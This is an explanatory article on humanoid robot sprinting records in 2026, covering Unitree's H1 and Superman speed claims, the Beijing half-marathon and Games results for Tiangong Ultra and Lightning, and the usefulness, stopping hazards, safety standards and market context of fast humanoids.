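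The ranking is weak evidence of which method is best, because the robots differ and the teams had different aims. Lin and colleagues trained for speeds up to 2.2 metres per second, which is a jog. Their method might also work for sprinting, but these tests don't show whether it would. None of the four robots came close to the H1's reported 10.1 metres per second.

### Why the result looks odd

Huang and colleagues describe earlier sprinting robots as having flailing arms and rigidly upright torsos. Reporters noticed something similar in the H1's "rapid mechanical stepping". A learned gait can look strange even when training succeeds, because the score used in training may not reward looking human.

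When Wei and colleagues removed the reward for following a human-based guide movement, the simulated G1 ran slightly faster, at 6.06 metres per second instead of 5.96, but its distance from the guide rose from 0.8 to 12.2 on their measure. That measure is somewhat circular, because it compares the robot with the same guide it had been rewarded for following. The speed comparison doesn't have this problem. The natural-looking run was less than 2% slower, though a maker that cares only about a record would still have a reason to leave out the human guide.

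The best running form also depends on the body. Even a perfect recording of Usain Bolt would be a poor guide for the H1, which has shorter legs and no toes. A robot's joints and motors also differ from a human's joints and muscles, so it may run better with a different form.

Lin and colleagues found some evidence for this at jogging speeds. To compare with their own method, they trained a G1 with recordings of people. Its movement looked more human, but it followed the speed command less accurately and used more energy over most of the range. It also ran in much the same way at every speed, with long periods in the air even when walking would have been enough. The result may not carry over to sprinting, where the robot has less freedom to choose how it moves.

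Arm movements also help keep a running robot steady. *Achieving Stable High-Speed Locomotion for Humanoid Robots with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced many falls at high speed to the swinging leg, which twists the body. The researchers rewarded the robot for controlling its overall rotation, and it learned steadying arm movements that no one had specified. Such movements need not resemble a sprinter's pumping arms. The H1 in the April video had no hands, so it might have needed to swing its arms further for the same effect.

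A stiff torso may simply reflect the engineers' choice. Many scores include points for keeping the body level, which is a sensible precaution for walking but can persist into a sprint. Huang and colleagues include these points in their score, along with a target for body height.

At still higher speeds, even a policy trained with human recordings drifts away from them. Huang and colleagues report that their robot began to crouch and exaggerate its arm swing, exploiting whatever its hardware did best. There was no better alternative in the recordings at those speeds. The researchers consider finding suitable recordings for fast running an unsolved problem.

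### Balancing without sight

The Noetix policy balances without a camera, using only a motion sensor in the torso and the sensors in the robot's joints. The simulated ground had gentle slopes and bumps of up to 3.5 centimetres. Huang and colleagues write that stairs or irregular ground would require sensors that detect the surroundings.

Staying in a lane is a different problem, because the policy's 63 inputs include the torso's tilt but not the compass direction the robot faces or the position of the track. A robot that starts in the middle of a standard 1.22-metre lane and runs one degree off course will be 1.75 metres to the side after 100 metres, well into the next lane. To keep the middle of its body inside the lines, it has to hold its average direction to within about a third of a degree.

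Training like Noetix's does not provide that accuracy by itself. Under the heading-direction reward, a robot one degree off course loses only about 0.03% of the available points, too little to matter next to the rest of the score. The correction has to come from outside the balance policy, either from a person with a remote control or from a system that can locate the lane. The H1's drift in the April video is consistent with good balance and little or no such correction. The camera Honor put on Lightning's hip addresses the same weakness.

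According to Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*, an H1 ran at high speed in August, then veered off course and crashed during preparations in Beijing. The description suggests that its steering failed before its balance, although a robot that is starting to fall can also veer.

Olkin and colleagues show how the two systems can work together. Their running policy follows only speed and turning commands. A separate program uses a lidar to map nearby obstacles, plans a path around them and sends the policy new commands. The G1 dodged obstacles outdoors this way while running at about 2 metres per second. In the longer outdoor runs, a lidar also estimated the robot's position and direction ten times a second, which a simple controller used to keep it on course.

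Fitting the same system to a sprinter would be harder. At 10 metres per second, the robot would travel a metre between position estimates, compared with 20 centimetres at 2 metres per second. Following the same curve around an obstacle would also take 25 times as much sideways acceleration, so the robot would have to either slow down first or detect the obstacle much earlier and turn far more gently.

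## Has the speed been beaten since April?

X-Humanoid's Tiangong Ultra beat the April speed on 26 August 2026, when it ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds. Its average speed, including the start, was 11.57 metres per second, above the peak of 10.1 that Unitree reported for the H1 in April. On 17 August, Unitree also claimed a peak of 12.66 metres per second for a new robot, again in a company video.

Tiangong Ultra's time is much better evidence than either of Unitree's peak speeds, because it comes from a public race over a fixed distance against other makers' robots. By late August, the same model had also averaged more than 10.1 metres per second over 400 and 1,500 metres, at least matching the H1's peak speed.

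### The half-marathon on 19 April

Beijing held its half-marathon for humanoids eight days after Unitree released its video. Honor's Lightning won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026). Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo set the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds in Lisbon in March.

Lightning averaged 6.97 metres per second over 21 kilometres, so it did not beat the H1's peak. But its average was close to the 7.14 metres per second that the Noetix robot averaged over only 100 metres.

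Another Honor robot, steered by remote control, crossed the line first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, averaging 7.28 metres per second. It lost the title because the scoring favoured robots that navigated by themselves, as about 40% of the field did. For it to lose, the organisers must have counted its time as at least 4.4% longer than it was.

An H1 also took part. China Central Television, relaying a Reuters retrospective, reports that the H1 completed its final sprint with nobody running alongside, but gives no time or placing. Honor's robots took the first three places, the third in about 53 minutes, so the H1 placed fourth or lower. More than 100 teams entered, and 47 finished.

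### Unitree's "Superman"

Unitree made its next speed claim about a new robot nicknamed Superman. Yicai Global's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) gives its maximum speed as 12.66 metres per second and its leg length as 85 centimetres, 5 more than the H1's. Unitree said it had spent just over three months developing the robot and still had many improvements to make.

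The claimed speed is 25% higher than the H1's reading. It is also 2% or 3% higher than Usain Bolt's peak, depending on which analysis of his Berlin race one uses. A measurement error of that size could erase the lead over Bolt.

The evidence has the same weakness as in April. TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026) notes that Unitree disclosed no detailed test protocol, including what surface the robot ran on and whether it could repeat the result. The video appeared two days before Unitree's shares were due to start trading in Shanghai, so the company had a strong reason to publish an impressive number, though this does not make the number wrong.

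### How the races in Beijing worked

The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place from 22 to 26 August in Beijing's National Speed Skating Oval, an indoor arena. In the running events, robots taller than 1.4 metres competed in the large group and shorter ones in the small group, according to 上游新闻's *100米9秒39打破人类纪录！世界人形机器人运动会开幕，宇树预赛小组垫底* (2026). Forty teams entered the large group's 100 metres, which had nine heats, a second round on 25 August and a final on 26 August.

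The rules on autonomy were stricter than in the half-marathon. An operator could give the robot one command to start, and the robot then had to run the whole race by itself (刘, 2026, *从“害羞狂奔”到1500米耐力赛，机器人一天多次刷新人类纪录*). The only exceptions on the track were the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races. At the first Games in 2025, many operators ran alongside their robots, and some robots knocked people over.

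X-Humanoid's engineers also changed how their robots steer. In 2025 the robots mostly followed the painted lines, but in 2026 they located themselves on a map of the track, so they could stay in their lanes without constantly tracking the lines. This makes the races a fuller test than Unitree's April video, in which the H1 drifted and may have had help with steering.

Teams often raced under names that did not identify the robot's maker, and several teams could use the same model. Tianzhuo and Tianjiao, for example, both used Tiangong Ultra robots. *视频|百米新纪录8.64秒！中国人形机器人再创新纪录* (张, 2026) describes Tianjiao, which won the 100 metres, as a joint team of Peking University and X-Humanoid.

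### From 9.39 to 8.64 seconds

The first 100-metre race time below Bolt's 9.58 seconds came on the opening night, in the ninth heat. The runners were Tianzhuo's Tiangong Ultra, a Lightning and a robot from Unitree's team. *机器人运动会百米跑进9秒39，打破博尔特纪录* (曹, 2026) reports that Lightning led for most of the way before Tiangong Ultra passed it near the finish. Tiangong Ultra won in 9.39 seconds, Lightning took 9.47 and Unitree's robot 12.41.

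The late overtaking fits what X-Humanoid engineer Guo Yijie said after the race. Guo thought Lightning started and accelerated better, while Tiangong Ultra had the higher top speed, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026).

Both robots improved in the second round three days later. Lightning ran 8.94 seconds and briefly held the Games record, until Tiangong Ultra ran 8.86, as 快科技's *8.86秒轻松超越博尔特！人形机器人百米竞速再次刷新纪录* (2026) reports. Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) correctly credits the three records of 9.39, 8.86 and 8.64 seconds to the Tiangong Ultra model but omits Lightning's 8.94-second record.

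In the final, Tiangong Ultra robots came first and second, according to Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026), and a Lightning team took third. The winner crashed into a padded barrier after crossing the finish line.

| Date | Robot | Distance and time | Average speed | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Lightning | Half-marathon in 50:26 | 6.97 m/s | Race |
| 22 August | Unitree team's robot | 100 m in 12.41 s | 8.06 m/s | Heat |
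| 22 August | Lightning | 100 m in 9.47 s | 10.56 m/s | Heat |
| 22 August | Tiangong Ultra | 100 m in 9.39 s | 10.65 m/s | Heat |
| 23 August | Tiangong Ultra | 400 m in 38.15 s | 10.49 m/s | Final |
| 23 August | Tiangong Ultra | 1,500 m in 2:21.64 | 10.59 m/s | Final |
| 25 August | Lightning | 100 m in 8.94 s | 11.19 m/s | Second round |
| 25 August | Tiangong Ultra | 100 m in 8.86 s | 11.29 m/s | Second round |
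| 26 August | Tiangong Ultra | 100 m in 8.64 s | 11.57 m/s | Final |

The improvement since the first Games is larger than the official times suggest. Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) compares 8.64 seconds with Tiangong's 21.50 in 2025, but the 2025 figure was reduced by a time credit. The robot actually took 26.87 seconds, so its average speed has roughly tripled in a year. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives the best time of 2025 as "over 12 seconds", probably a slip for 21.

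### Which robot ran 9.32 seconds?

Press reports credit a time of 9.32 seconds to two different robots. *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes it to Lightning in a practice run before the Games. An IT之家 headline also attributes it to Lightning.

But Xinhua's *Humanoid robots beat men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) says that a robot ran the 100m in 9.32 seconds during the preliminary events on 22 August, two hours after the 9.39-second run. Xinhua does not name the robot, but Global Times's preview of the final lists 9.39, 9.34 and 9.32 seconds as preliminary times by Tiangong robots from different teams.

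The simplest explanation is that both robots ran 9.32 seconds, Lightning in practice and a Tiangong robot in a heat. Robots this close in speed could easily record the same time to the hundredth of a second. Alternatively, one outlet may have credited the time to the wrong robot and others copied it. The race result is better established than the practice time, because Xinhua and Global Times both report a 9.32 in the preliminaries, whereas nobody has described how Honor timed the practice run.

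The question stopped mattering for the record on 25 August, when both models ran under nine seconds.

### Faster than the H1's peak for a whole lap

Tiangong Ultra won the large group's 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than the human record of 43.03. Three Lightning robots followed in 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026).

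All four robots therefore averaged about 10 metres per second or more over the full distance, including the bends and the standing start. The winner averaged 10.49 and the first Lightning averaged 10.14, both faster than the H1's single reading of 10.1. The third robot averaged 10.09, practically the same as that reading.

In the 1,500 metres, Tiangong Ultra averaged 10.59 metres per second for nearly two and a half minutes, faster than its average over 400 metres. A slow start explains at least part of the difference, because time lost while accelerating lowers the average less in a longer race. If the robot lost three seconds at the start of each race, its speed after accelerating would have been about 11.4 metres per second in the 400 metres and 10.8 in the 1,500.

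Holding that speed is a separate problem from reaching it. Han Gang, who works on motion control at X-Humanoid, told 刘 that the joints heat up over the laps, which can disrupt a lean into the bend that worked well on the first lap. Several robots did not finish the 1,500 metres.

The small robots were not far behind. Xinhua's *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026) reports that Team Tianxiao's robot won the 100 metres in 11.98 seconds, an average of 8.35 metres per second. Tiangong Omni, an X-Humanoid robot less than 1.4 metres tall, won the 400 metres in 45.66 seconds. It ran bent far forward with its hands near its face. Han said the low posture let it take longer steps while keeping a high cadence.

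The relay shows how much this speed depends on a clear lane. A Tiangong team won the 4 × 100 metres in 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, more than six times as long as one Tiangong Ultra took to run 400 metres alone. It was the only team to complete the race and reach the final. Team member Shan Songjunjie told Global Times that handing over the baton was one of the hardest parts, because robots following preset paths at speed could easily collide on a track 2.1 metres wide.

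### How Unitree did

Unitree's own team finished last in its heat. Its robot ran 100 metres in 12.41 seconds, an average of 8.06 metres per second. Tiangong Ultra finished three seconds ahead in the same heat, and the winner of the small group was also faster than Unitree's robot. No team under Unitree's name reached the final.

Unitree's robots had done much better at the 2025 Games, where H1s won the 400 metres in 1 minute 28.03 seconds and the 1,500 metres in 6 minutes 34 seconds. Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026) reported on 24 August that the company had won no track medals at the 2026 Games.

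On the evening of the heat, Unitree said in a statement that it had cut back its entries because it lacked time, new robots and testing. It said it had concentrated on products for mass production, and it apologised for not preparing properly. It also noted that some of the Unitree robots at the Games belonged to customers or partners who had developed them further. The explanation is plausible, since a robot tuned for one event has a large advantage. An investor at the Games told 刘 that robots prepared specially for the competition usually do better.

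Reports of the heat name Unitree's team but not its robot, which may have been an H1, a Superman or another model. Using the earlier approximation for a sprint, 100/*V* + *T*, a robot with the H1's top speed of 10.1 metres per second would finish in 12.41 seconds if it lost about 2.5 seconds at the start (*T*), which would be slow but not absurd.

A robot that reached 12.66 metres per second would have to lose about four and a half seconds at the start to finish so late. The result is therefore compatible with Unitree's April claim but does not support its August one. It does not refute the August claim either, because the team may have used an older robot or limited its speed to keep it upright.

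### Why a timed race is stronger evidence

In a race, the organisers set the distance and time the runs, and a bad run counts as much as a good one. Unitree, by contrast, chose which run to publish. Spectators and broadcasters can also roughly check a race result with a stopwatch.

Small errors also matter less over 100 metres. A timing error of a tenth of a second would change Tiangong Ultra's average by only about 0.13 metres per second. Its average would drop to the H1's 10.1 metres per second only if the clock was wrong by 1.26 seconds or the track was almost 13 metres too short. There is no evidence of an error close to that size.

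A time credit like the one in 2025 would be a more serious problem. If the organisers had again multiplied the times of autonomous robots by 0.8, Tiangong Ultra's actual time would have been 10.80 seconds, and its average speed 9.26 metres per second. But every robot in the 100 metres had to run autonomously, so a credit would not have changed the order. Reuters also reviewed video of the 9.39-second run. If that time had included a credit, the run in the video would have lasted about 11.7 seconds, and the reviewers would almost certainly have noticed.

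Tiangong Ultra started the final from rest, so its top speed must have been higher than its average of 11.57 metres per second. If it lost 1.3 seconds at the start, as Bolt did, the same approximation gives a top speed of 13.6 metres per second. If it lost two seconds, the approximation gives 15.1 metres per second.

Tiangong Ultra probably ran faster than Superman's claimed 12.66 metres per second. To finish in 8.64 seconds without exceeding that speed, it could have lost no more than about 0.74 seconds at the start. That would take an initial acceleration of 17 metres per second squared, nearly twice Bolt's, even though the robot starts upright and without blocks. If it instead accelerated at a steady rate, it would have had to reach 12.66 metres per second within the first nine and a half metres. These figures are estimates from a simple model, but the model would have to be badly wrong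 for Superman to have been faster.

The race is also limited evidence because it took place indoors, where there is no headwind, and World Athletics does not ratify times by robots. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes that the robots competed in their own categories and conditions, so their times do not replace any human record.

### Wang Xingxing's forecast

In March, Wang forecast that humanoids would be "a bit faster than Usain Bolt" by mid-2026, running 100 metres in under ten seconds. Another company's robot achieved this, later than he predicted.

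Tiangong Ultra ran the first race time under ten seconds, 9.39, on 22 August, almost eight weeks after the end-of-June deadline. Xinhua took the time from the results notice at the venue. Lightning's practice run may have been earlier, but Lightning is also a rival's robot, and Honor was preparing it for the August Games. Unitree's H1 had not shown a time under ten seconds by the deadline.

Even if Wang meant top speed, Unitree first claimed a speed above Bolt's peak on 17 August, about seven weeks late, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

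Wang was wrong about the date but right that humanoids were close to outrunning the fastest human. Extrapolating from the 2025 Games, where the best robot needed almost 27 seconds, would have produced a much less accurate forecast. He also underestimated how much faster than Bolt the robots would become. He had predicted "a bit", but by the end of August the best time was 0.94 seconds faster than the human record.

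### The best marks now

No faster humanoid run appears to have been reported between September and early December 2026. Live Science's summary of 5 September gives 8.64 seconds as the robots' best time. In November, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) still used the April half-marathon as the example of robots overtaking people. Neither article rules out a later, little-noticed run, and companies in this field often announce records by posting a video.

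Tiangong Ultra now holds the best timed mark, 8.64 seconds for 100 metres, and Unitree's Superman has the highest claimed speed, 12.66 metres per second. Both are faster than the H1's 10.1 metres per second.

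## Does running fast make a humanoid robot more useful, or more dangerous?

Running fast makes a humanoid somewhat more useful, because the motors, cooling and balance it requires also help a robot walk and carry things. It does little to help with handling objects and coping with surprises, which are the harder parts of most jobs. Running fast is also dangerous near people, because a 62-kilogram robot moving at 10 metres per second needs about 10 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard. A working robot would rarely need to move that fast, though, and at walking pace the greater danger is that it falls on someone.

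### The case for speed

According to Yiru Zhou, Unitree's founder Wang Xingxing argues that robots need advanced mobility before they can perform complex tasks. He is partly right, because a robot that falls over when someone brushes past it can't carry a tray or take a box upstairs. But those tasks need good balance at ordinary speeds, and few jobs require a robot to run at 10 metres per second.

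Zhou Di, whom China's science ministry lists as an expert, made a more specific case to Hu. Zhou Di argued that the April run depended on high-torque motors and on software that corrects the robot's balance within milliseconds, and that extreme tests refine abilities robots need outside controlled settings, such as adapting to complex terrain. The claim about terrain is the weakest part of the case, because the H1 ran on a flat track.

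Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the August sprints a significant milestone. He says in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) that balance, control, impacts, motor performance and mechanical strength all become more challenging as a robot speeds up. A sprint can therefore expose a weak joint or a slow controller that would cause no trouble at walking speed.

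Leg strength is the part of running that transfers most directly to other work. In the earlier estimate for the H1, each leg pushes down with an average of about 1,520 newtons while its foot is on the ground. A robot of the same weight needs only about 420 newtons from each leg to stand holding a 23-kilogram box. Legs that can sprint could therefore carry heavy loads, if the arms and hands could hold them.

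A useful humanoid robot would also have to work for hours without overheating, which a sprint lasting seconds doesn't test. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan said that motors could already manage short runs, but that cooling was the bottleneck over longer ones. The half-marathon win by Honor's liquid-cooled robot, Lightning, is therefore better evidence than Unitree's sprint that a humanoid could work a warehouse shift.

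### Why laundry is harder than sprinting

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called the April half-marathon "a stupid publicity stunt". He objects mainly to what people infer from it. A person who can run a half-marathon can almost certainly cross a crowded room without hurting anyone, but that doesn't follow for a robot that engineers have prepared for one task on a route mapped in advance. It follows even less for the H1, which drifted while running along a straight track.

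*A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports the same view of the August sprints, that running fast on a known course is far easier for a machine than folding laundry. One reason is that each stride of a sprint closely resembles the one before, so a simulated robot can rehearse it millions of times and engineers can score it by speed. A towel is harder to simulate because it changes shape whenever the robot touches it, and the robot has to see its new shape before choosing the next movement.

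Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, uses loading a dishwasher as an example. The robot has to find a plate in whatever light the kitchen has, judge how hard to grip it, move it without hitting anything and put it in the right place. Roberts thinks the hardest part is noticing that something has gone wrong, such as a plate slipping, and working out what to do. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time would complete the task only about 60% of the time, unless it could recover from its mistakes.

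Hands are a large part of the problem. Zheng Lei, chief economist at the fintech company Samoyed Cloud, told Hu that robots still struggle to pick up shards of glass. Zheng is not a roboticist, but Roberts makes much the same point about grip. The H1 ran without hands in April, so that run is not evidence about grip.

In Zhuang's *A Chinese Robot Beat Usain Bolt’s 100-Meter Record*, Alan Fern, who helped set the robot Cassie's Guinness record, calls cutting the time for 100 metres from Cassie's 24.73 seconds to 9.39 in four years an "enormous achievement". But Fern attributes the improvement to better hardware and refined control, and compares it to Formula One, where some of the engineering eventually reaches ordinary cars but nobody considers a faster lap a revolution in transport.

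Fern was more impressed by a robot at the August Games that played tennis against a person. It had to track the ball, decide where to go and time its stroke against an opponent it could not predict. The tennis robot would have been far slower than Tiangong Ultra over 100 metres, but its abilities are closer to those a robot needs in a busy workplace.

### Humanoids at work in 2026

About half of the events at the August Games had no counterpart in human athletics. These included sorting books, laying bricks and picking up beans with tweezers. Roberts considers them the true test of progress because they expose small difficulties, such as a cable at the wrong angle or a package that shifts. China's official *People's Daily*, which has an incentive to promote the industry, wrote during the Games that housekeeping and caregiving robots were still in "the pilot and validation phase".

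Factories and warehouses are further along, since their owners can control the surroundings. Agility Robotics, the maker of Cassie, has put its Digit robot to work for Amazon and Toyota, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Japan Airlines is testing Unitree's G1 on baggage and cargo at Tokyo's Haneda Airport. China Daily reports that the trials will continue through 2028, so they show that a serious customer is interested, but not yet that the robot is worth its cost.

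Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded Agility, told the Associated Press that the real measure of progress is whether humanoids can work autonomously for hours and produce economic value. Hurst has a commercial interest in that measure because Agility sells warehouse robots, but the company's experience supports it. Agility spent much of the past two years getting Digit to work safely in a warehouse, long after the robot could walk.

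Wang's forecast also suggests that legs are no longer the main obstacle. According to CnTechPost, Wang said in the spring that AI models for robots still perform poorly in unfamiliar situations and lack good training data, and that a major advance would take two to three years.

### How the sprinters stopped

Most of the robots that ran the 100 metres on the opening night of the August Games crashed into the padded wall at the end, and one caught fire, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. After the final, staff sprayed fallen robots with fire extinguishers and carried almost all the runners away on stretchers. A robot in the weightlifting event hit the judges' table. The robot Lightning had crashed into a barricade at the half-marathon in April and stayed down until its handlers stood it up.

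Robots crashed in training too. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes one that, shortly before the Games, hit a wall, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. This may be the H1 crash that Mullick reported in the same month.

Zhuang writes that many of the racing robots did not seem able to slow down by themselves, and TechRadar's *Robots have smashed human world records for the 100m sprint* calls stopping a major engineering challenge. But the crashes are weaker evidence of that difficulty than they look, because only the time to the finish line counted and the organisers had padded the wall, so teams had little reason to spend training time on braking. Guinness required Cassie to stop and stand still after its record run, and it did, though it was running less than half as fast.

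### Energy and stopping distance

The energy of a moving robot is

*E* = ½*mv*²,

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. For 62 kilograms at 10 metres per second, that gives 3,100 joules, as much as the robot would gain by falling from a height of about 5 metres. If it brakes at a steady rate *a*, it stops in a distance of

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*).

A robot running at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes two seconds and 10 metres to stop. Its kinetic energy and braking distance both grow with the square of its speed. If it takes a fifth of a second to detect an obstacle and react, it runs another 2 metres before it starts braking.

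| Speed | Energy | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | With a 0.2 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (a brisk walk) | 70 J | 0.2 m | 0.5 m |
| 3.3 m/s (H1 in 2024) | 340 J | 1.1 m | 1.7 m |
| 5 m/s | 775 J | 2.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 10 m/s (H1 in April 2026) | 3,100 J | 10 m | 12 m |

Five metres per second squared is already hard braking for a runner. The ground has to push the robot backwards with about half its weight, so the shoes or soles need a coefficient of friction of at least 0.5. A dry running track provides that easily, but a wet, polished floor may not. The feet also have to land well ahead of the body, or the braking force will tip the robot forward. At five steps per second, the robot has to place its feet this way for about ten steps before it stops.

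If the robot failed to stop and hit a stationary 70-kilogram person, and the two kept moving together, the person would suddenly be travelling at 4.7 metres per second. The two bodies would have to absorb about 1,600 joules, and the robot's metal parts give less than flesh. A human sprinter of the same weight at the same speed would carry the same energy, but would usually see the person and swerve.

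Fire is a separate hazard. The standard H1's full battery holds 3.1 million joules, about a thousand times the kinetic energy of the sprinting robot. A crash that damages the battery can therefore release far more energy than the impact itself, which is a good reason to keep extinguishers beside the track.

### Why the robot can't simply switch off

The usual emergency stop on an industrial machine cuts the power. A wheeled warehouse robot then stays upright, and brakes can hold it in place. A humanoid falls, because it needs its motors to keep correcting its balance.

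At 10 metres per second, cutting the power might increase the robot's stopping distance. If the legs went slack, the hips would take about 0.4 seconds to fall 0.8 metres, and the robot would travel 4 metres in that time. It would then slide about another 10 metres if the coefficient of friction were 0.5. The total of about 14 metres is longer than the controlled stop, and nothing would be steering the robot. This is a rough estimate, because a tumbling robot could stop sooner or bounce in another direction.

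A humanoid robot can fall dangerously even when it is hardly moving. If a 62-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 490 joules, seven times the energy of its forward motion at a brisk walk. The forward motion carries more energy than the fall only above about 4 metres per second. A standard H1 is 1.8 metres tall, so even a stationary one needs about that much clear space on every side. Limiting a robot's speed makes it much easier to stop but doesn't remove the danger of a fall.

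Agility's answer is to lower the robot before it can fall, so that it has less distance to drop. Its Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, detects people and can move aside, stand still or sink to a seated position when someone approaches. Tangermann describes it dropping to its knees in a promotional video as a person comes round a corner.

A sprinting robot would have to brake before using the same approach, which again takes 10 metres. It would also need working motors, sensors and software. An ordinary emergency stop is valuable because it works even when the software has failed, and a humanoid has no equally simple fallback.

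### The missing safety standard

No published ISO standard yet covers an industrial robot that has to balance itself, though one has been proposed. According to MTA, a British trade association for manufacturers, the standard for driverless industrial trucks (ISO 3691-4) excludes machines with actively controlled stability, the standard for industrial robots (ISO 10218) does not deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots (ISO 13482) does not apply in industrial settings. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, concluded that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still.

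ISO, the international standards body, is drafting ISO 25785-1 to fill the gap. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a robot-parts supplier that takes part in the drafting. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft that still needed a wider ISO vote and final approval. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel project to adopt it as a European standard.

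ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines a dynamically stable robot as one that needs active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". According to the public summary, the standard is meant to cover all significant hazards, which must include falls, but the summary gives no fall test, speed limit or minimum distance from people. Novanta says the drafters want to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, so the final standard may not set one minimum distance for all robots.

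ISO 25785-1 will also be limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a race in front of spectators, a stage show or a robot in someone's home. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in September that a separate international standard will set tests for walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Passing those tests would be better evidence of usefulness than a sprint, but they would measure performance, not safety around people.

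Companies may deploy humanoids outside safety cages before the ISO rules are ready. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects this to happen within 18 months, by about April 2028. ISO's timetable runs until about July 2028, and standards often take longer than planned. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards or cybersecurity.

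### Who buys Unitree's robots

Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, which draws on the share prospectus. The average price of its humanoids fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 167,600 yuan (about $25,000) in 2025, which many university laboratories can afford. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* lists performances and customer service as smaller markets. The Unitree robots that companies such as State Grid and PetroChina use for inspection are four-legged.

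Speed matters more to Unitree's sales with these customers than it would if the company sold mainly to factories. A laboratory writes much of the software itself, so it pays for a capable body with strong joints and a robust frame. A factory manager needs a robot that finishes a task reliably, and a sprint doesn't test that.

Unitree shipped 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and Wang set a target of 10,000 to 20,000 robots for 2026. Its rival AgiBot has since taken the lead, shipping 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 43.1% of the world total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Those figures imply a world total of about 22,500. Unitree shipped fewer than AgiBot, so it could still reach the lower end of its target but would need a very strong second half to reach the upper end.

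Demand may also be fragile. HSBC's analysts warned in July that the surge in shipments might not last another year or two unless the robots' AI improves significantly (Gordon, 2026, *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%*). Later that month, the United States banned new foreign-made robots, closing a market that provided 18% of Unitree's revenue in 2025.

### The share offering

Unitree applied in March to raise 4.2 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, by selling 10% of its shares. It raised about 6.1 billion, 45% more than planned. Investors paid 150.80 yuan a share, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That price valued the whole company at 61 billion yuan.

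Caixin's *Chinese Robot-Maker Unitree Soars 629% in Shanghai Debut* (2026) reports that the shares began trading on 19 August at 1,100 yuan, up 629%. They closed up about 460%. Gordon puts the company's value after that close at $66 billion, but this figure matches the opening price. The closing value was about $51 billion.

The price then fell to 404.03 yuan on 15 October and recovered to 666 by 29 October, more than four times what the first investors had paid. Yicai's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) puts the price at 465 times annual earnings on 26 October, against an average of 38.5 for Chinese makers of general equipment, so investors were evidently paying for robots that Unitree had yet to build.

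The company's spending shows that it thinks those robots need better AI. Unitree set aside 2 billion yuan of the proceeds, nearly half of the original 4.2 billion, for AI models. Research spending in the third quarter rose 250% to 127 million yuan, mostly because of AI, and profit fell 17% even though revenue grew 70%.

### What a record video is worth

A record video is cheap advertising for a company that sells to robotics enthusiasts and was about to sell shares. Zhuang links the attention such displays attract to Unitree's first day of trading. The link is plausible, but the share price is poor evidence for it. The memory-chip maker CXMT also rose by 460% on its first day in Shanghai in July. Gordon explains that large first-day gains are common there because regulators try to keep offering prices low.

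Unitree released the April video about four months before investors subscribed for shares, so the video may have raised interest in the offering. The "Superman" video came out on 17 August, a week after subscriptions had opened at a fixed price. It could have lifted the shares' later trading price, but it could not have increased the 6.1 billion yuan that Unitree received.

Customers also learn little from a record about the robot they would receive. Koetsier points out that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, but not how it handles the rare, messy situations that decide whether it is safe. That applies to the April video, and the robot in it was not the standard H1 that customers can buy. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues in the same article that a maker earns trust by showing how its robots keep learning from failures, which no video of a single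 run can show.
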